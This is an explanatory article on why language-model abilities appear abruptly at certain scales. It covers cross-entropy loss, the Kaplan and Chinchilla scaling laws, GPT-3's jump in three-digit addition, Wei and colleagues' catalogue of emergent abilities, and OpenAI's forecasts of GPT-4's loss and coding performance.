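# Why new AI capabilities appear at particular scales, and whether they can be predicted

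## Loss, scale and what emergence means

Large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As developers trained larger models, these predictions improved along regular curves that researchers can extrapolate to models not yet trained. The models' abilities have improved less regularly. On some tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, small models failed almost completely and a much larger one succeeded, and nobody had predicted the size at which this would happen. Researchers call such cases emergent abilities. They disagree about whether the changes are as abrupt as they look, what causes them, and how far anyone can forecast the next one. To show why this matters for safety, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes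 able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities. This would be harder to handle than the same skill arriving predictably.

### Training and scale

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "the cat jumped on the", it might give "table" a probability of 0.2, "bed" 0.1 and "of" almost zero. It computes these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, the model repeatedly receives a passage and outputs its probabilities for the next token. Each time, a procedure called backpropagation works out how to shift each parameter so that the token that really came next would have received a slightly higher probability. If the finished model reflects the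 fact that apples grow on trees, to use CSET's example, it does so because that fact helped to predict text, not because a programmer entered it.

Running this loop over an enormous amount of text is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, which follows, developers finetune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's capabilities, and prompting, finetuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit them, though he grants that newer methods blur the line. Elicitation complicates any claim that a model lacks an ability. CSET notes that asking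 a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training.

Scale means the size of a training run. Researchers measure it by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. These measures usually rise together, but not always. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give the example of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher, which used similar compute although Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion). They conclude that no single number captures scale, and that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data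 can lower it.

### Loss

Loss, in full cross-entropy loss, is the average penalty for the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A tester takes text that the developer kept out of training, notes the probability *p* on each correct token, takes minus the logarithm of each, and averages over all *N* tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss is better. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one it gave 0.5 adds 0.69, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

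OpenAI reports that GPT-4, its main model of 2023, had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's internal code. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the model's perplexity is *e* raised to the power 0.91, or about 2.48. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2.48 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among roughly two and a half equally likely tokens. Its inverse, about 0.40, is the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token.

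"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which Lambert uses to define perplexity in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. If a test has only two tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.9 and 0.18, the penalties are 0.105 and 1.715, which average 0.91. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.40, while the ordinary average is 0.54. A loss of 0.91 therefore does not mean that the model gets 40% of tokens right. In program code, many tokens, such as closing brackets, are nearly certain, and a few are very hard to guess.

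The figure also depends on choices unrelated to the model's quality. In base-2 logarithms, 0.91 would mean a perplexity of 1.88 and a typical probability of 0.53. Lambert warns that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity, and the newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists differing tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and datasets among the obstacles to comparing developers. To help with this, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total penalty by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

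Loss cannot fall to zero on real text because some of the text is unpredictable. For example, no reader could know for certain what name a programmer will give a new variable. In information theory, the expected loss is the sum of the text's entropy, which is its irreducible unpredictability, and a penalty for how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only the penalty. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not know the entropy of its own test set.

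### Power laws

The regular curves of loss against scale are power laws, formulas of the form *y* = *a·xᵏ* with *a* and *k* constant. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the example of a square, whose area is its side length to the power 2, so doubling the side always quadruples the area. For loss, *x* is a measure of scale and *k* is negative. They cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 from early work on vision, language and audio. Each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by 0.85 if the exponent is −0.07, and by 0.45 if it is −0.35.

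Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *y* = log *a* + *k* log *x*, the equation of a straight line with slope *k*. A power law therefore looks straight on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by ten. This makes it useful for forecasting, because a developer can train several small models, draw a line through their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger. Researchers call the fitted formula a scaling law. The method assumes that the line continues, but it must eventually flatten, because a pure power law with a negative exponent approaches zero, while the loss on real text has a minimum above zero.

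### From loss to task scores

A task score is a model's result on a particular test, and it can stay the same while loss improves. For example, suppose three imaginary models are asked "What is 348 + 275?" (the answer is 623). They output one digit per token and always choose the digit with the highest probability. All three assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct first digit and 0.8 to the correct last digit. They differ only in the probabilities they assign for the middle digit, where the likely mistake is to forget to carry and write 1 instead of 2. The metric is exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is correct.

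| Model | Probability on the correct middle digit | Probability on the wrong digit 1 | Loss over the answer | Output | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 613 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 613 | 0 |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 623 | 1 |

The loss drops by a quarter from the small model to the medium one, but the score stays at zero. The next drop is smaller in absolute terms, yet the score goes from zero to full marks. A benchmark averages many such questions, and the average rises more steeply when more of them flip from wrong to right at around the same scale.

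Real models show the same divergence. Wei and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 benchmarks, and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still close to chance. They noted that this did not explain why the scores then jumped or let them predict the scale at which the jump would happen. The contrast has still become standard teaching, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it alongside the claim that some jumps come from the choice of metric. Pretraining loss is even less closely tied to any one skill, because it averages over every token in the test text. Sums may make up a tiny fraction of those tokens, so a loss such as 0.91 is not enough to tell whether a model can add.

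### Three meanings of emergence

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace the term "emergence" to the Victorian writer George Henry Lewes in 1877. The best-known modern source for the idea is the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which never uses the word. Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but argued that this doesn't let anyone reconstruct the world from those laws, because new properties appear at each level of complexity.

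His examples are molecules. Ammonia is a lopsided pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, as its nitrogen atom tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. The same laws govern all three molecules, but lopsidedness averages out in ammonia and is permanent in sugar. Working upwards from the laws can also take a long time. Physicists had all the laws they needed for 30 years before they explained superconductivity.

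Emergence in this complex-systems sense concerns the relation between a whole and its parts, such as an ant colony and its ants. CSET observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent by that standard, since nobody can identify it from the individual parameters. This definition is therefore too broad to distinguish the cases that surprised people.

Wei and colleagues cited Anderson but defined emergence more narrowly, as an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. CSET points out that this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the rest of the paper relies on both. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin remark that without these conditions nearly every human ability would be emergent, since children also acquire language they once lacked, and they explicitly add sharpness and unpredictability to the definition. Three-digit addition is the usual example.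 In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) report accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. That is a large rise, but the largest model is about 13 times the size of the next, and three data points can't show how steeply accuracy rose between them.

In a looser sense, common in the press, an ability is emergent if nobody programmed it in. CSET's example is a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which described AI systems as "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". No scientific definition of emergence has included the idea that models teach themselves. Some academic papers come close to the loose usage. Krakauer and colleagues list several that call analogical or legal reasoning emergent only because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. This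 usage tells us nothing about scale, because it applies to a small model's grammar as much as to a large model's mathematics.

Krakauer and two colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science, want to restore the stricter scientific meaning of emergence. In their main example, an engineer can predict a fluid's flow from its pressure and total mass without knowing the position of every molecule. Those few "coarse-grained" variables are what has emerged. For a language model, they ask for a similarly compact description inside the network that accounts for the new behaviour and makes the individual weights irrelevant to predicting it. They list five signs, of which at least some should hold: a new organisation that comes with size, an abrupt change of phase, compressed internal representations, new basic elements for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over to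 different tasks.

On this view, a sudden rise in score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A half-written computer program may do nothing until someone adds the final control loop, but its sudden success is not a sign of emergence. A possible example of emergence without an increase in scale is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. This example is disputed, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

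The review *Emergence* (2025) disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues about the 2022 work, holding that it made the comparison with a phase transition, such as water freezing, "concrete and rigorous". Krakauer and colleagues have the stronger argument. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" combines billions of interacting parameters and a vast body of text, and a curve of scores does not show whether the network has reorganised internally. However, their demanding standard for explanations does not remove the practical problem, because a model that abruptly gains a dangerous skill is a concern whether or not its internal changes meet a physicist's definition of a phase transition.

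### Three separate questions

Whether a jump is real is a question about sharpness, which is how abruptly a score rises as scale grows. An apparent jump might result from the metric used, or from a lack of tested models at the sizes in between.

Explaining why a capability appears at a particular scale requires identifying something that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations, but they offered the intuition that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers. The internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for is relevant to this question.

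How abruptly an ability appears does not determine whether it could have been predicted. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature, and a gradual improvement can surprise everyone if nobody tested for it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the general prediction that larger models will have unexpected new abilities can never fail, because it does not specify an ability or a scale. For a prediction to be testable, it has to name the task, the score and the scale before the larger model exists.

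## 2020–2022: loss proved predictable, single abilities did not

From 2020, researchers had formulas that gave testable predictions of a model's loss. They had no comparable formula for single abilities, and over the next two years several abilities appeared at model sizes that nobody had predicted.

### Loss against parameters, data and compute

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Hestness and colleagues with suggesting as early as 2017 that deep-learning performance often scales predictably across tasks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this scaling in language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web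 pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

When text was plentiful and training ran long enough, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* in a simple way:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The large constant is the size at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1. It depends on the tokenizer and the vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to it. The exponent is what matters for forecasting. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Ten times the parameters multiplies it by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% cut whatever the starting point. The formula gives 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.99 for one with 10 billion. The loss falls steadily as models grow, but halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

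Similar formulas hold for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training compute, with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. Each formula applies only when the other factors are not the bottleneck. The compute trend spans eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. As models improved, their loss on other kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and books, stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trends at the top of their range.

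These formulas are fitted to data, and no accepted theory explains why they hold. In 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* said it was still unclear why cross-entropy follows a power law. Confidence in an extrapolation therefore depends on how accurate earlier ones have been.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor that a pure power law lacks. Their team at DeepMind modelled loss as a function of both the parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

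L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. *A/N^α* is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal. *B/D^β* is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. As *N* and *D* grow, both penalties shrink as power laws and the loss approaches *E*.

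The exponents, around 0.3, look much larger than Kaplan's 0.076 because they apply only to the penalties, which are a small part of a large model's total loss.

The formula was meant to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on less text. (For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.) Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

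Hoffmann's team traced the disagreement partly to Kaplan's training setup. Kaplan's team had trained every model with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the weight updates shrink. This made shorter runs look worse than they could have been. Most of Kaplan's models were also small, many under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann's team found that the trend curved slightly at larger scales. As a result, a trend that had looked straight over many orders of magnitude led developers to favour models that were too large for their training data.

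As a test, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, using the same compute but 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The recommendation held up better under later checks than the published constants did. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered the results of 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024).

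| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The 2022 team had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early. One of its lead authors confirmed the mistake. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size needed about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that DeepMind had used and the paper's two other estimation methods. The revised constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

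For a model with Chinchilla's size and training data, the predicted loss is 1.92 with the old constants and 1.97 with the new ones. The two versions differ more on how much of that loss further scaling could remove, which is 0.23 with the old and 0.16 with the new. So a fit can describe a model's loss well and still leave the remaining room for improvement quite uncertain.

The difference in loss between two models is also a poor guide to how much their abilities differ. The revised formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

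Even loss gets harder to predict the further a forecast extends beyond the observed runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used an improved fitting procedure to fit the Chinchilla formula to the smaller training runs in DeepMind's data, then predicted the loss of the larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened, and the paper concludes that the formula is poorly suited to forecasting. The formula is usually used to choose the ratio of parameters to data, which is less demanding. Still, forecasters of loss had a trend to extrapolate, while small models' scores on some abilities barely changed with scale.

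### GPT-3 learns to add

GPT-3's average accuracy improved with model size as steadily as its loss did. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reproduces a chart of this average, which covers 42 benchmarks. Results on some individual benchmarks did not follow the same pattern.

OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports results on ten arithmetic tests for all eight sizes of GPT-3. Each test has 2,000 problems, scored by exact match. The researchers used few-shot prompting, putting 50 solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters.

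| Model | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Small (125 million parameters) | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| Medium | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| Large | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| XL | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% |

The six smallest models spanned a fiftyfold range in size, and none reached 1% accuracy on three-digit addition. Extending that trend would have predicted failure for the largest model as well. The two-digit results were a better clue, because accuracy there rose most sharply one model size earlier, between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. Harder versions of the skill appeared later, and the largest model scored only about 25% on four-digit problems and under 10% on five-digit ones. A forecaster with the results up to 13 billion parameters might have guessed that three-digit addition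 was coming, but would have had no basis for predicting that the largest model would reach 80%.

Memorisation does not seem to explain the result. The researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17 of them. The model's mistakes also included failing to carry a 1, which suggests errors in calculation rather than recall.

The size of the jump depended on how the model was prompted. The largest model got 65.5% of the three-digit sums right with one solved example in the prompt and 34.2% with none. But more examples lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score, from 15.4% with one to 8.4% with fifty.

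In the same paper, scores on several other tests, which required unscrambling the letters of a word, improved fairly smoothly with model size. But no model could read a word spelled backwards, and even the largest scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The scaling laws did not predict how scores on each task would change with size.

### The argument about safety

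Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic based a policy argument on this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Their first example of an abrupt ability was GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition. On MMLU, where guessing yields 25%, every Gopher model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model reached 60%. Their last example, a series of Google models that write computer programs, is weaker because the score about doubled when model size doubled. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

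Ganguli and colleagues compare smooth loss and abrupt abilities to climate and weather. Seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day because single data points vary far more than broad averages. Similarly, one task is a tiny part of everything a model might output, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. The comparison shows that the two patterns are compatible, but it doesn't help predict the next jump. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when or why these jumps happen.

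Because loss falls reliably with scale, and lower loss tends to bring better results on average, a company can estimate in advance what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be. This makes the investment less risky, so more companies build larger models. But they cannot predict which specific abilities a new model will have. If small models lack a harmful ability, safety tests on them will miss it, and the developer may first discover it in a system that is ready for release.

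An ability can also go unnoticed after training, because people can ask a language model about almost anything and developers can't test every request. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 finetuned for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to discuss any subject with it and so use GPT-3's general abilities. The researchers also ran a small experiment in which language models became more usable as simple recommendation systems as they grew, an ability developers rarely test for.

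All three abrupt examples are harmless skills, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. It is reasonable to infer from a skill like addition that one like hacking could also appear abruptly, since pretraining rewards any skill that helps to predict text, dangerous or not. But the 2022 evidence could not show how often dangerous abilities would appear abruptly, or how much warning related tests might give.

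### The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities

In June 2022 Wei and colleagues gathered scattered cases of abilities that only larger models had. On tasks given in a prompt, they looked for scores that stay close to random up to some scale and then rise well above random. Their main chart shows eight such tasks across five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

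| Task | Training compute with scores near chance | Training compute with scores well above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication) | All smaller models in both families | 2 × 10²² FLOP (GPT-3, 13 billion parameters); 10²³ FLOP (LaMDA, 68 billion) |
| MMLU | Up to about 10²² FLOP | 3–5 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla) |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | Up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3 and Chinchilla) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM, 540 billion parameters) |

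Word in Context, on which the largest GPT-3 scored at chance, is the most instructive of these for forecasting because experts had tried to explain the failure. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested a network of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the usual left-to-right design, but its score rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters. The earlier flat curve therefore did not show that larger models of the same basic design would also fail.

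The thresholds also vary between models. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to reach the threshold for arithmetic. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons, but nobody had run the experiments needed to separate their effects.

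New training methods could shift a threshold much further. Google researchers at first found that finetuning on written instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Others soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Finetuning models to write out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at just 40 million parameters, while GPT-3, with over 4,000 times as many, rarely added five-digit numbers correctly when it had to answer directly. So a claim such as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters" applies to a particular model family and way of asking.

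Wei and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the kinds of task on which performance jumps. They used BIG-bench because its contributors had labelled their tasks with keywords such as "common sense" or "multilingual". Two of them sorted 210 of its tasks by hand into those on which performance improved smoothly, those on which it jumped, and those on which no model beat chance. About 40 fitted none of these groups, often because they had too few questions to give a stable score. Wei and colleagues concede that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement.

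They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. The keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks included analogical reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding. Logical reasoning did not stand out, and mathematics had a relatively low share even though arithmetic was the first famous example. Performance on dozens of tasks stayed flat for every model, including chess problems and 8 of the 13 tasks tagged as visual reasoning. A task's type would have been little help in forecasting whether performance on it would jump.

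### Scores and loss on the same tasks

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that the metric creates the jump. They agreed that exact match could hide gradual progress on long answers, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation. When they scored three text-generating tasks with metrics that give partial credit for resembling the correct answer, the jumps remained. They also pointed to multiple-choice tasks, which do not require a long answer free of errors. This point is weaker, because each multiple-choice question is still marked either right or wrong. In 2023 other researchers reanalysed these results and attributed the jumps much more to the metrics.

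Their measurements of loss on six BIG-bench tasks don't clearly support either side. As the BIG-bench team had also found, loss fell while scores were still near chance, up to about 10²² FLOP for the LaMDA models they tested. But on the three tasks that required a written answer, loss began to fall faster at about the scale where scores began to rise sharply.

On the three multiple-choice tasks, loss fell for the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Larger models assigned fewer extremely low probabilities, which improved the average loss for every option. The probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose, so much of the earlier improvement in loss did not show that the model was learning to tell the answers apart. Using loss as an early warning on such a task would require tracking the gap between right and wrong answers, and in these results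 that gap widened too late to give much warning. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

The jumps also appeared when Wei and colleagues measured scale by loss instead of compute or parameters. They plotted Gopher's and Chinchilla's MMLU scores against the models' perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. The curve had much the same shape, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in these models.

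### The gaps between model sizes

Part of the apparent abruptness comes from how few models the researchers had. In the MMLU results, the two largest Gopher models had about 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the two largest Chinchilla models had about 7 billion and 70 billion. Gopher's accuracy rose from about 25% to 60% between its two largest models, a gap of more than five doublings in size. The chart would look the same whether accuracy had risen 6 or 7 points with each doubling or had stayed flat until 200 billion parameters and made the whole gain after that.

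Large gaps between the model sizes tested can make gradual improvement look like a threshold. Readers see several models fail and the next one succeed, but that next model may be 40 times larger. Testing more sizes in between would show whether the score rose gradually or jumped. The gaps don't exaggerate how steeply the score rises, because a straight line between two points on a curve is never steeper than the steepest part of the curve between them.

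The usual logarithmic axis for compute adds to the impression of a sudden jump. Suppose a score grows in direct proportion to compute, and four models, each with ten times the compute of the last, score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. On the chart, the first two points are near zero, the third is slightly higher and the fourth is at the top. The score seems to jump at the end, even though it grew tenfold at each step.

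The spacing between models also makes the published thresholds imprecise. Each threshold is the compute of the first model that succeeded, so the ability may have appeared anywhere between that model and the one before. For Word in Context, those two models were versions of PaLM trained with about 3 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eightfold range. For three-digit addition, Wei and colleagues list GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version as the threshold, but it got only 8.4% of the sums right in OpenAI's few-shot test. Most of the rise in accuracy came between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a range in which OpenAI's series has no model.

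## 2023: what OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4 and what its leaders could not explain

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it also described forecasts that its staff had made before the model finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecasts of its loss and of one measure of coding skill were accurate. In interviews that year, OpenAI's leaders were much less sure which abilities a new model would have, and a lawyer who wrote about two of the interviews reported an admission that nobody knew why the abilities appeared.

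### The loss forecast

A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings until one works. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave predictably across a wide range of scales, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Forecasting the final loss was a way to check these methods. A loss well above the forecast would have suggested that something in the training broke down at that size.

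They trained a series of smaller models by the same method, measured the final loss of each, and fitted this formula:

L(C) = aC^b + c

*C* is training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows and the loss approaches a floor, *c*, like *E* in the Chinchilla formula. OpenAI's chart expresses compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so *C* is 1 for GPT-4 and its forecast loss is *a* + *c*.

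OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data so that no model could do well by having memorised it. The codebase was also convenient because it was large. OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures. The staff made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used none of its partial results.

The report describes the smaller models as using "at most 10,000x less compute", which read literally would allow a model nearly as large as GPT-4. OpenAI must have meant that none used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its forecast therefore extrapolated across at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute, about seven times the roughly 1,400-fold difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

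On the published chart, GPT-4's loss falls on the line fitted to the smaller models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, calls the model the company's first large one whose training performance it could accurately predict. Outsiders could not verify much of this, because OpenAI made the forecast privately and published it together with the result. OpenAI also gave no numerical error for the forecast and did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and nobody outside the company could repeat the test on its private codebase. This single success is good evidence that the curve continued to GPT-4, but not that it would continue to the next model.

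### The coding forecast

To test how often a model's programs work, which loss on a codebase doesn't measure, OpenAI used HumanEval, its benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model reads a description of a function, writes the function in Python, and succeeds if the code passes a set of automatic tests. By sampling many attempts at the same problem, researchers can estimate a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

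OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed a power law once it had transformed them:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

*E_P* is the average over *P*, a set of problems. The left-hand side has the same form as loss, but uses the pass rate on each problem instead of the probability of each token. Because *α* and *k* are positive, the average penalty shrinks towards zero as compute grows.

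In this example, which uses invented numbers, each tenfold increase in compute halves the average penalty. The last column shows the typical pass rate, which is the geometric mean over the problems.

| Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Average penalty | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (measured) | 4.60 | 1% |
| 0.0001 (measured) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 0.001 (measured) | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.14 | 87% |

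The measured pass rates rise by 9 percentage points and then by 22, with no obvious rule for continuing the series. The penalties halve each time, so halving them three more times gives the forecast for the full-size model.

If a small model never solves a problem, its average penalty can't be calculated, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Very low success rates cause almost as much difficulty, because a model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts will show no successes in about 90% of samples of 1,000. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts.

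OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before the training began. The forecasts were based on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published chart shows that the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

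OpenAI's method for forecasting GPT-4's coding performance was an advance on 2022, when nobody had a method for forecasting even one useful skill. But it worked for groups of problems rather than single ones, because performance on a single problem sometimes got worse as models grew. It also worked only where small models already had some success. OpenAI hypothesised that the same formula holds for every problem in HumanEval, but it could not test this on problems whose pass rates were too low to measure. The method cannot forecast a skill that is completely absent in small models, which is what the 2022 definition of emergence describes, because there are no earlier successes to extrapolate from.

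### A trend that changed direction

The same section of the report also says that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a winning task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In this task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a person might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happen to win. Taking the bet was still a mistake, because it loses $89 on average.

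The prompt contains several solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that a decision was right if it turned out well, and fail on the final question, where a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. Accuracy fell as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 got almost every question right.

Someone who extended the earlier trend would have been wrong about the direction of change as well as its size. Jason Wei and other researchers at Google had recently seen the same reversal in their largest model. Nothing in the earlier models' scores showed that the reversal was coming, or at what scale, though it is easy to suggest a reason afterwards. For instance, moderately capable models may be good enough to copy the pattern in the examples, while only a stronger one works out the odds.

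### The admission reported by a lawyer

The strongest account of what OpenAI's leaders conceded is Ralph Losey's 2023 article *Surprising Admissions by OpenAI Leaders Made in Recent Interviews*, published on a website for specialists in electronic evidence. Losey wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had said that no one really knows how or why human-like intelligence suddenly emerged from GPT after scaling.

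Losey was describing an episode of *Possible*, a podcast hosted by Aria Finger and Reid Hoffman, a former member of OpenAI's board. He places the interview in July 2023, but the listing for Possible's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman on AI and the future* (2023) gives 3 May. For the discussion of scale, he refers readers to 16:57–18:24, in a chapter titled "Building GPT-4", and paraphrases it without quoting it. The passage he transcribes, which begins at 19:07, is about regulation and the gradual release of new models, and neither Altman nor Brockman discusses why abilities emerge in it. Brockman comes closest to an admission when he says "we're still very much in the early days here", but he is talking about learning to deploy the technology safely.

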